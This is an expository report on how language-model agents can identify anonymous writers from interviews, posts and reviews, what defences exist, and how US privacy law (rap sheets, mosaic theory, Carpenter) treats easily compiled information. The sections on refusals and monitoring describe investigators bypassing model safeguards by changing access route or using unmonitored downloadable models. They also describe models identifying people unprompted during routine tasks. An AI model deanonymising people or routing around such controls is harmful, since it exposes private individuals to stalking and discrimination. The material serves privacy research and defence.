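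The data cannot show that the system reaches 90% precision with 9% recall when only one account in 10,000 has a match. To do that, it could wrongly name at most about one in a million of the people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. The result depends on the system having wrongly named none of them at that threshold. A single false name would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%. Even with none in 5,000, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision at about 1.5%. At the same error rate, precision would still be about 60% if one account in 100 had a match. The evidence is therefore fairly good when matches are uncommon but weak when they are extremely rare.

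### Interviews without an answer key

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. An AI system had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) soon linked some of the interviews with scientists to the scientists' publications. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the transcripts and that it had not intended the redactions as a privacy safeguard.

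Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the scientists and concluded that it had identified nine. The participants' names are not public, so the researchers could only check whether the details in an interview matched a person's papers, university page and other public information. A good match is strong evidence when a scientist describes an unusual project at length, but someone else in the same laboratory might match nearly as well.

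Ko and colleagues independently confirmed six cases among the same scientists. They could not tell whether these were the people Li had found, because neither study disclosed the names. They had the same difficulty with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. Their agent examined 40 histories chosen for their local and professional detail and produced ten names that public evidence supported. They say such cases show that identification happens, but not how often.

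Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews and repeated the search up to four times whenever it named a person. They accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three runs. Of 72 interviews the agent had linked to a person, 42 passed. Another method added one, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of all interviews. Repetition filters out lucky guesses but does not catch a mistake that a model makes every time. The share is far below nine in 33 partly because most of the 1,250 people were not scientists and had no publications to match.

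To test the models against known identities, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The best models named the person behind about 48% of the interviews. Six of the model set-ups were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence, which suggests that a confident match in the real interviews deserves some trust. On average, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

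The errors in this test would have harmed real people. Sometimes the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. Publishers of such interviews also have a legal reason to care how often identification succeeds, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not cover anonymous information.

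### Were these people unusually easy to find?

The 987 people in the LinkedIn test had publicly linked their own accounts, so they had little reason to hide and probably wrote more freely about their jobs and home towns than someone who relies on a pseudonym. Deleting users' names, personal websites and the names of projects they had founded only partly corrects for this. The researchers kept universities, colleagues' names and local cafés, many of which a careful writer would also have left out.

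Lermen and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate success against people who are trying to stay anonymous. They reply that nobody can check a guess about a person whose identity is unknown, and that the attack worked in several quite different tests. The test on split Reddit histories addresses part of the objection, since those users had not linked themselves to anything. But both halves came from one account, so the writer had no reason to sound like someone else in the second half. All the tests show that identification is possible, but recall at 90% precision ranges from 8.5% in the film forums to 67.3% in the split histories, and none of these figures is a good estimate for a whistleblower who words everything carefully.

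The models may also have seen the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training and remembered who wrote them. The researchers point out that memory alone would not explain why giving a model more time to reason raised recall in the film test from 5.2% to 8.5%. They add that having posts in the training data does not make people any safer.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify an author from a single piece of writing, with no web access, list of candidates or other samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. It also named the reviewers behind 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference.

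The result for the reviews is more worrying because a Reddit comment already carries its author's username, whereas the conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. The model had to identify the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere. One of the researchers had a record of the reviewers' identities from helping to run the conference, and ran this part of the study under ethics approval. On the publicly available texts, Fable 5.2's answers were right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more.

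This kind of recognition depends on how much a person has already published. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, named the right author for 92% of stories by writers it reported being very familiar with, but for none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. It also failed on every Reddit account with no earlier activity in the relevant forum. People who have written little in public are still hard to recognise from a single text, though an agent with a search engine may find them through the facts they mention.

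## Whether writers can hide the clues

People who want to stay anonymous can leave revealing details out of their posts or use software to remove them before posting. Either way, they now have to work for protection they used to get because identifying them took investigators so much effort. AI companies and websites can also make investigations harder.

### Removing names and places

Commercial anonymisers look for words in fixed categories, such as names and dates, and blank them out. Staab and colleagues ran one from Microsoft's Azure cloud service over the Reddit comments in their 2023 study. They set it to put asterisks in place of any mention of people, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money, and even words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the commenters' locations fell only from about 86% to 55%.

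The tool helped most where users had stated a fact outright. These figures cover location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Hardness of the clue | Original text | Anonymised text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.7 |
| 4 (often needs a web search) | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

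Level 4 is an exception to the pattern because many of its clues are names, such as the name of a local event, which the tool can blank out. Judging by the percentages, level 5 has only 13 cases, so the drop there is a difference of one answer.

Indirect clues survive redaction because they contain no explicit identifiers to delete. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. Regional slang and habits of spelling and grammar also give people away. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a scientific paper. Its explanation cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist view of one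 economic debate, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar.

Masking names does little to prevent deanonymisation either, because a job description combined with a project and a span of years can still single someone out. Wen and Li masked the names in 143 of their artificial interviews, choosing ones where at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified the person. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, but 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one set-up.

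### Spotting the clues yourself

Writers are poor at seeing what a stranger could work out about them from their text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short artificial comments each and asked which of eight traits an AI system could infer. Each comment gave away one trait, which participants recognised 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), and frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

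The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 27.6% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50.0% of the time. Rescriber, a research tool that finds personal details in chatbot prompts, succeeded 24.0% of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12.0% when it used vaguer words. Both Rescriber figures exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to change. Its designers built it to catch explicit details, so this test was harder than its intended use.

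One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the location better by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and changing the monarch to a man.

Most participants made less useful changes. In a sample of 124 rewrites, 60% involved paraphrasing, which often reworded the text around a clue but left the clue in place. Rewrites that paraphrased hid the trait 37% of the time, compared with 67% for those that used more general terms and 63% for those that deleted something. The researchers had tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so all three rates are higher than they would be for rewrites in general, but the ranking is still informative.

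Outside a survey, nobody tells writers which trait their text exposes, so without help they probably succeed in hiding it less than 27.6% of the time. But they might try harder to hide their own secrets than a stranger's.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Language models can look for the clues that people miss. In the method Staab and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model plays the attacker, guesses the writer's traits and gives its reasons. A second model changes the passages that led to those guesses. The two repeat this until the attacker can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

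The researchers tested the method on 426 of their Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 as the simulated attacker, the rewriter and the final attacker. Azure's tool lowered the final attacker's accuracy from 86.7% to 66.3%. The new method lowered it to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The simulated attacker's guesses made a large difference, since five rounds of rewriting without them worked less well than two rounds with them.

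Fifty people also rated the rewritten text higher than Azure's, which used asterisks. On their 1-to-5 ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the GPT-4 versions averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, while Azure's scored 0.38 and 0.47. The rating for meaning fell with more rounds, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

Broad facts were much harder to hide than precise ones. After three rounds of rewriting, the attacker still named the right country in 46.1% of cases but the right city in only 1.3%. Some correct guesses came from stereotypes. The attacker guessed that the writer of a comment about shades of lipstick was a woman even after rewriting had removed every reference to her sex, and hiding that clue would have required changing the topic.

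Awkwardly, this method requires the writer to send the private text to an AI company. For *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model that does the whole job on the writer's own computer. They tested it on artificial comments, using the more recent model GLM-5 as both the attacker and the judge of how much meaning survived.

| Version of the text | Attacker's accuracy | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
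|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| Local model, best overall balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| Local model, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

Azure's tool achieved almost nothing here. The local model protected people better than the larger one, but its meaning score of 0.42 suggests that many comments no longer made the writer's point. *Look Twice before You Leap*, a 2025 paper on local anonymisers, warns that small models running this kind of loop tend to ruin the text. Even the most private setting barely reduced the share of correct guesses about income, from 56.1% for the original comments to 53.6%.

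Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also found that a defence can learn to fool one specific attacker. When they rewarded their model for making the attacker used in training guess wrong, it disguised clues instead of deleting them, and a stronger attacker recovered many of them. They fixed this by penalising any confident guess, right or wrong. Anyone who posts today faces the same problem, because the text may stay online until a stronger attacker exists.

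Rewriting a text also partly protects its writer from being named. Desai and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to make texts less recognisable while keeping their content. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified who wrote 10.4% of Reddit comments, down from 16.8% before rewriting. On a set of unpublished peer reviews, its accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting helped least with stories and research papers, perhaps because their subject matter identifies the writer as much as their style does.

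Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones works better than paraphrasing. When Wen and Li did this to their 143 interviews, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, and every set-up failed on 44 of them. Several models detected the contradictions but classed them as transcription errors. However, false details don't help someone who needs an answer about their real illness or employer.

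### Refusals by AI companies' models

In the 2023 Reddit study, models from Meta and OpenAI refused none of the profiling requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter for sensitive content may have caused those refusals. In Lermen and colleagues' study, a model similarly refused to summarise 83 Reddit users' comments because of inappropriate content.

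Current models seldom refuse to name a text's author. Of the models Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, for under 2% of texts. The rate depends heavily on how someone accesses the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used the developer interface, which an investigator can also choose.

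A model can identify someone while doing ordinary work, so refusing explicit requests to identify people would not be enough. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one without names, that had exactly one person in common. When they asked which person appeared in both, GPT-5 found the match in 85% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 92%. When they asked only a routine question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, GPT-5 still made the match in 13% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 77%.

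A standing instruction to protect privacy had a much larger effect, but it sometimes made the model much less useful. In the version of the test where the user named a target, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's success rate from 98% to 3%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's success rate fell from 85% to 2%, while its task completion fell by only five points.

Wen and Li found such instructions less dependable. Average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell to 21.6%, but individual set-ups ranged from 0% to 58%. Of the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after the model had found it in a search. Of the same answers, 58% still described the person in detail, so a reader could often identify them with one more search.

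*Stop Tracking Me!*, a 2026 paper, proposes that writers edit out clues and also search for small changes to a text that make an attacker's model refuse to analyse it. An investigator could then switch to a model that does not refuse.

### Monitoring and downloadable models

Lermen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could also watch for customers who misuse their models, but they do not test the idea. A company might notice an account that submits thousands of strangers' comment histories, but it would have much more trouble noticing someone who submits a single history, because that looks like ordinary use.

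Nobody monitors a model that an investigator downloads and runs privately, and the investigator can leave out any privacy instruction. The downloadable models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's full test, all of which identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Investigators who search the web for clues can therefore easily avoid company controls.

Company controls still matter, at least for now, when a model names an author from memory, because the strongest models are available only through the companies that run them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only downloadable model that Desai and colleagues tested on this task, named 5.4% of the anonymous conference reviewers, about a tenth of the share that Fable 5.2 named.

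### Limits on collecting posts

Websites can make the text harder to collect. Lermen and colleagues propose limiting how fast software can request user data, detecting automated copying, and restricting bulk downloads. They did not test these measures either, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out whom they would slow.

Suppose the invented forum with a million users lets each account read 100 people's histories a day. The investigator who found 410,100 users worth profiling would need more than 11 years with one account, or 41 days with 100 accounts. The limit would not hinder a stalker interested in one person. Such limits therefore mostly protect people of little value to an investigator. They also slow down researchers and archivists who have good reasons to copy a forum.

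Limits don't affect copies that already exist. The comments in the 2023 Reddit study came from a public archive, and Ko and colleagues could still study search histories that AOL had released 20 years earlier. Desai and colleagues add that deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

### What each side pays

Rewriting a comment with GPT-4 cost just under 3.5 cents per round in the 2024 study by Staab and colleagues. The Reddit profiles in their earlier experiment held about 11 comments each, so three rounds of rewriting would cost up to about $1.17 per profile. GPT-4 had profiled the same people for just under 4 cents each. At those prices, a defender would pay up to 30 times as much as an attacker, and up to $105 to put 1,000 comments through three rounds.

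Small local models remove most of that expense. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh put the cost of their model at roughly 1% of GPT-4o's. Each round of guessing and rewriting takes 13.8 seconds, so five rounds take a little over a minute per comment. The writer must then check that the rewrite keeps their meaning.

The effort of that checking is harder to reduce. Writers have to check every post before anyone has shown an interest in them, and a tool that examines each post separately can miss clues that matter only in combination. An investigator can wait for a better model and may need only one comment the writer posted in a hurry.

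## The Reporters Committee case: public records that were hard to find

People can't edit what court clerks and police officers write about them, and much of it is available to anyone who asks. In *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court still found a strong privacy interest in a summary of such records, largely because the originals were hard to collect.

### A request for one man's criminal history

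The FBI keeps criminal histories known as rap sheets, which in 1989 covered more than 24 million people. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, along with details such as date of birth. Police forces around the country supply the entries, and the FBI normally keeps each sheet until its subject turns 80.

A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, asked the FBI for the records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's Crime Commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures. The company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the records after their subjects died but refused to release Charles Medico's. According to the Reporters Committee, the journalists had gone to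 court in 1979, and the case took ten years.

They relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 7(C) covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to constitute an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy".

The journalists wanted only the entries that were matters of public record. They argued that Medico's interest in hiding a list of those events was close to zero because courts try and sentence people in public. The appeals court largely agreed and told the trial court to check whether the information was available at its original source. Judge Starr dissented, pointing out that federal agencies also held copies of birth certificates, divorce decrees and mortgage records. Under the majority's reasoning, he said, agencies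 would have to release those records about anyone, to anyone, for any purpose.

### How the Supreme Court decided

All nine justices sided with the government, and Justice Stevens set out the reasoning shared by seven of them. He first considered whether Medico had any privacy interest, and called the journalists' view of privacy "cramped". He reasoned that almost every fact about a person is known to someone else, so privacy has to include some control over how far a fact spreads. He saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations across the country might find and a computerised summary held in one place.

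He then asked what the public would gain from disclosure. Under FOIA it does not matter who is asking or why, so anything the FBI gave a journalist it would also have to give a neighbour, an employer or a landlord. The only public interest that counts is citizens' interest in learning "what their government is up to". Records of Medico's arrests would have revealed nothing directly about the congressman's conduct or how the Defense Department awarded contracts. Stevens suggested that a request for records about the contracts might have qualified.

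When a private citizen's rap sheet reveals nothing about an agency, the privacy interest is at its highest and the public interest at its lowest, so the Court let agencies refuse all such requests without weighing each one. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, accepted the result but not the blanket rule. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress with a five-year-old conviction for tax fraud, who would have little ground to object if the FBI disclosed it.

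### Where effort enters the argument

The effort needed to find records affects only the size of the privacy interest. Stevens treated the cost of making rap sheets as evidence that their contents were hard to get. If the information had been freely available, the government would not have needed to spend money compiling it, and nobody would have needed FOIA to obtain it.

He also relied on people's tendency to forget. Computers preserve events that everyone would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80. In an earlier case, the Air Force Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary hearings on 40 bulletin boards, mostly without names. The Court still recognised a privacy interest, partly because other cadets might never have worked out who was involved, or might have forgotten.

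The argument that these records were hard to compile is much weaker if a model can assemble the same history for a few dollars. But Stevens also relied on evidence that doesn't depend on how long a search takes: Congress had limited who could receive rap sheets, 47 states restricted access to their own summaries, and the Privacy Act of 1974 reflected a general worry about government databases.

### When public facts become easy to find

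The Supreme Court widened Exemption 7(C) in 2004, for reasons that had little to do with the effort of finding records. Five government investigations had concluded that Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, killed himself. Allan Favish doubted this and asked for ten photographs of the body, as *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004) recounts. The Court ruled unanimously that the government could withhold them to protect the family's privacy. The Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004) calls this principle survivor privacy.

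Two appeals courts later reached apparently opposite conclusions about how the internet affects practical obscurity. In the first case, prosecutors had obtained phone location data without a judge finding probable cause, the usual standard for a warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for the names and docket numbers of the resulting prosecutions. The Justice Department had a list of 255 prosecutions and refused to release it.

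Judge Garland (2011), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Justice*, upheld an order to release the cases that had ended in convictions or public guilty pleas. He wrote that these convictions were not practically obscure, because anyone could find them in PACER, the federal courts' online database, or by typing a name into Google, and the department's own press releases often named the defendants. Each entry would also reveal only one recent conviction, whereas a rap sheet covers a lifetime. (Judges were starting to draw the same distinction between scattered facts and a full record in cases about police tracking.) Unlike Medico's arrests, these cases would show the public how the government used a disputed technique.

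In the second case, the Detroit Free Press asked for the mug shots of four police officers facing bribery and drug charges. The federal appeals court that covers Michigan had held in 1996 that defendants had no privacy interest in their mug shots once they had appeared in open court. It overruled that decision by nine votes to seven. Judge Cook (2016), in *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. United States Department of Justice*, explained that a mug shot in 1996 appeared on television or in a newspaper and then effectively vanished. Twenty years later, an idle search could find it decades after the arrest, and some websites collected mug shots and charged people to take them down. The court still allowed disclosure but required agencies to weigh each request.

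Judge Boggs drew the opposite conclusion in his dissent. He argued that any digitised court filing can turn up in a casual search, and that the ease of finding a fact suggests it is public. He also thought the reasoning about rap sheets did not apply to mug shots, because a mug shot is not a compilation.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile than Boggs acknowledged. Garland reasoned that the release would add very little to what people could already find. The mug shots, by contrast, were in government files, and releasing them would have put something new online indefinitely. They also conveyed more than the bare fact of a charge, because mug shots suggest guilt, which is why judges try to keep them from juries. Easy searching makes a first release more harmful, but it leaves the agency with less to protect once a fact is online.

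### Keeping court files off the internet

FOIA does not cover the courts, which have their own rules about what to put online. In Virginia, anyone can read non-confidential civil files at the courthouse during business hours. Most of the state's circuit courts also offer the files online, but only to lawyers, their staff and some government agencies. Courthouse News Service, which reports on civil litigation, asked for the same access in Prince William County and sued when the clerk refused.

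Virginia defended the rule with evidence about bots, programs that run searches automatically. On the state's other court websites, bots had entered every possible case number in order. One system did not display birth dates, but users and bots had worked them out by trying values in sequence until a record appeared. Bots could stay just under the state's search limits, and people the state banned could register again. Visitors to a courthouse cannot download anything and have to print documents one at a time.

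A federal appeals court accepted this defence by two votes to one. In *Courthouse News Service v. Smith*, Judge Rushing (2025) treated the rule as a reasonable limit on where and how people read the files, since they could see the same documents at the courthouse. She cited the rap sheet case for the difference between scattered facts and a single collection. The alternative was to remove personal details before posting the files, which one clerk estimated would more than quadruple his redaction costs.

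Virginia law thus preserves a barrier that once existed because records were on paper. Surden warned against restoring old barriers unchanged, because they also stop useful searches. Courthouse News is an example, since its reporters have to visit courthouses that can be hundreds of miles apart. Judge Gregory, dissenting, argued that the state was favouring lawyers' uses of the records over journalists' uses. He would have applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

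Federal courts sometimes impose a similar barrier. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes an appeal by Khan Suri in which a procedural rule required the public to go to the courthouse to read the parties' filings. The news site The Intercept asked the court to lift the restriction, and Khan Suri did not oppose the request.

A required courthouse visit, like a limit on bulk downloads, does little to stop someone interested in only one person. The public can look up Virginia dockets online, so that person can find out which files to ask for, print them at the courthouse and have a model read the scans.

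### Publishing facts from public records

Once someone has lawfully obtained a record, the state has little power to stop them publishing it. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not penalise a broadcaster for naming a dead rape victim whose name was in public records. Stevens cited that decision in the rap sheet case when he explained that what privacy means in FOIA is a separate question from whether someone can sue over a publication.

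The Court went further three months later in *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989). A Florida newspaper had printed a rape victim's full name in its list of police reports, which broke state law and the paper's own policy. A jury awarded the woman $75,000, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a state cannot punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment is needed to protect an interest "of the highest order". The Court applied this rule even though the sheriff's department should never have released the name.

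These rulings put most of the burden on whoever holds the record, because the holder's mistakes are hard to undo. They protect people who publish truthful information, but not someone who publishes a false inference. The information must also be a matter of public significance, which a stranger's old debts may not be. Nor do the rulings protect an employer who reads a compiled history and quietly rejects an applicant, because the employer has not published anything.

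A second Virginia case tests whether the state can control records after lawyers have downloaded them. State law forbids lawyers from sharing files from the online system, with penalties ranging from loss of access to disbarment. The appeals court did not rule on this ban in 2025, because Courthouse News had not identified a lawyer who would share files if the ban were lifted. Courthouse News and the newspaper group Lee Enterprises then brought a new case.

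In May 2026 Judge Jones found it plausible that the ban was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it happens. *News outlets show Virginia court rule likely prior restraint on speech*, Courthouse News' own report, quotes his view that the state might have less restrictive ways to protect litigants. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Appeals* (2026), he paused the case on July 2 and let the state's officials appeal because there was substantial room for disagreement. If the publishers win, a single lawyer could put a file online permanently, and the need to visit a courthouse would protect privacy much less.

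### Rebuilding the summary with a model

The rap sheet decision lets the FBI refuse to hand over its summary, but does not stop a private party from making another one. Apart from separate laws on data brokers and search engines, the main obstacle is the work of finding the records, deciding which ones concern the same person, and understanding what the charges and outcomes mean. Bots already do much of the finding, and language models can now help with the rest. Rushing's opinion addresses bots that harvest records but does not address models that interpret them.

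Unlike the official history, a rebuilt one would still lack sealed cases, files that exist only at a courthouse, and many arrests that never led to a conviction. When the Supreme Court ruled, 47 states kept such arrests out of public summaries or released records of them only in narrow circumstances.

A criminal history compiled by a model would probably contain more errors than the FBI's, though even FBI rap sheets sometimes include entries about other people with similar names. Suppose a model collects eight records, each with a 95% chance of belonging to the right person. If the errors are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all eight do. An employer could not check the history by asking the FBI under FOIA. The applicant could request their own rap sheet and show it to the employer, but that might reveal arrests the model had missed.

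The legal rule should survive even if models make it easy to compile something like a rap sheet. The Supreme Court put the public interest in Medico's record at about zero, so even a modest privacy interest would outweigh it. The rule is also categorical, so the FBI does not have to prove that a particular person's history is hard to find. Other records are less protected, because Garland's reasoning suggests that a court may order their release once the same facts are readily available elsewhere, at least when they show what the government is doing. The decision still protects the official rap sheet, but the employers and landlords Stevens worried about can get an unofficial, less reliable version.

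Easy machine inference could also give agencies new reasons to refuse requests. Garland noted that courts consider what people could do with a document as well as what it contains. An earlier ruling held that if releasing a document would probably lead to an intrusion, it does not matter that there are "two or three links in the causal chain". In the Air Force Academy case, the Supreme Court accepted that deleting cadets' names might not be enough, because former colleagues could recognise them from other details. Strangers can do the same with a model, so an agency could argue for much heavier redaction.

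Journalists worried about overuse of the privacy exemptions long before language models existed. Cameron and Daugherty (2001) complained in *One opinion spoils spirit of federal access law* that agencies had relied on the rap sheet decision to restrict press access, with the courts' approval. Garland did limit such refusals by dismissing harms that were little more than speculation. Agencies may now find it easier to show that a harm is more than speculation, because researchers have shown how often models can identify people from text without names.

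## From Jones to Carpenter: the mosaic theory of police tracking

The rap sheet case was about records that the government already held. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits how the government gets information, by forbidding unreasonable searches and seizures. A search here means a government act that intrudes on a protected interest, and police generally need a warrant to conduct one. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents had bugged a telephone booth, courts have asked whether the government invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

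Following someone along a public street did not count as a search, because anyone may watch what happens there. Police seldom followed anyone for weeks, because it took too many officers. Once tracking devices let police do this with fewer officers, some judges adopted the mosaic theory, the view that many observations together can be a search even if no single one is.

### A beeper on the road to Wisconsin

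Minnesota narcotics officers suspected a former 3M employee of buying ingredients for illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform that he was about to buy. He passed the container to another man, who drove it across the state line and began driving evasively. The officers gave up the chase and lost the signal. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked it up again near a cabin in Wisconsin. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, the officers obtained a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

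The cabin's owner argued that monitoring the beeper had been an illegal search, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the driver had shown his route to anyone who cared to look. He conceded that the officers would not have found the cabin with their eyes alone, but thought it enough that a police car could have followed the driver there.

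On this view, it did not matter how hard the tracking would have been without the beeper. "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality," Rehnquist wrote. Knotts had warned that the government would be able to watch any citizen 24 hours a day without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, the Court could decide then whether different principles applied.

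### Twenty-eight days of GPS

In 2004 the FBI and the Washington police suspected Antoine Jones of belonging to a drug ring. They obtained a warrant to install a GPS tracker on his Jeep within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so the courts treated the tracking as warrantless. Over 28 days the device produced 2,000 pages of data, including records of trips to a house where the ring kept drugs. Jones received a life sentence.

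The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned Jones's conviction in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), which is named after a co-defendant. Part of its reasoning concerned the effort of watching someone for a month. A stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but the chance that anyone would observe a whole month of them was "effectively nil", so he had not exposed the month's movements to the public.

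The court also considered what police can infer from repeated observations. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 report for Congress, illustrates this with visits to a liquor store. Police learn little about a person from one visit but a good deal from daily visits. The government had itself used this reasoning to protect intelligence sources, arguing that a seemingly harmless piece of information can matter to someone who sees the whole picture.

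The law professor Orin Kerr called the decision potentially revolutionary in a blog post that day, *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment*. Four of the court's judges wanted to rehear the case. Chief Judge Sentelle, dissenting in *USA v. Jones* (2010), saw "no material difference" between the beeper and the GPS tracker. He argued that the police had done the same thing in both cases and had merely collected more information in the second.

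The two arguments in *Maynard* can lead to different conclusions. If officers had tailed Jones in cars for 28 days, they would have learned just as much, so the argument about inference would make that a search too. The argument about effort gives less reason to object, because tailing someone in cars still takes as much effort as it always did. The D.C. Circuit expressly left open whether prolonged visual surveillance would need a warrant.

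### Alito and Sotomayor in Jones

All nine Supreme Court justices agreed in 2012 that the police had searched Jones, but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia's majority opinion called it a search because the police had physically intruded on the Jeep, attaching a device to it to obtain information. That reasoning does not protect someone whose phone already reports its location, because the police do not need to attach anything.

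Justice Alito, writing for four justices, thought the long monitoring itself was the search. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Extended surveillance had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified that effort. GPS made such monitoring easy and cheap. Surden had made much the same argument about court records five years earlier.

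Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets but wrote that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark", without specifying where it lay. He limited his conclusion to investigations of "most offenses" and thought a legislature might be better placed to draw the line.

Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices supported that view. She focused more on what a month of journeys reveals, such as a person's religion, politics and sexual relationships. She feared that people who know the government may be watching will speak and associate less freely. She also questioned the third-party doctrine, the rule that information voluntarily given to a business generally loses Fourth Amendment protection.

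The Congressional Research Service doubts that Alito's group adopted the mosaic theory. Alito may have meant only that a month of tracking would surprise an ordinary person. That protection would be much less durable, because people stop being surprised once they know that tracking is cheap. The mosaic theory does not weaken in this way, because it is based on what the combined record reveals.

### Phone records in Carpenter

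In 2011 a man confessed to a string of robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Michigan and Ohio, and gave the FBI some of his accomplices' phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained records showing which antennas Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. They used court orders that required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. The records gave 12,898 locations over 127 days, about 101 a day, and placed the phone near four of the robberies. The court sentenced Carpenter to more than 100 years.

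In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining the records was a search and generally required a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts repeated Alito's remark about difficulty and cost. He added that phone tracking is "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient compared to traditional investigative tools", since police can obtain the records with a click "at practically no expense".

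Roberts thought the records more intrusive than the tracker on Jones's Jeep. People leave their cars, but they carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. Police also had to choose whom to track with a GPS device before they started, whereas phone companies kept records on everyone for up to five years. The government argued that the data were imprecise, placing Carpenter only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Roberts answered that police could deduce his movements by combining the records with other information, and that having to infer them did not excuse a search.

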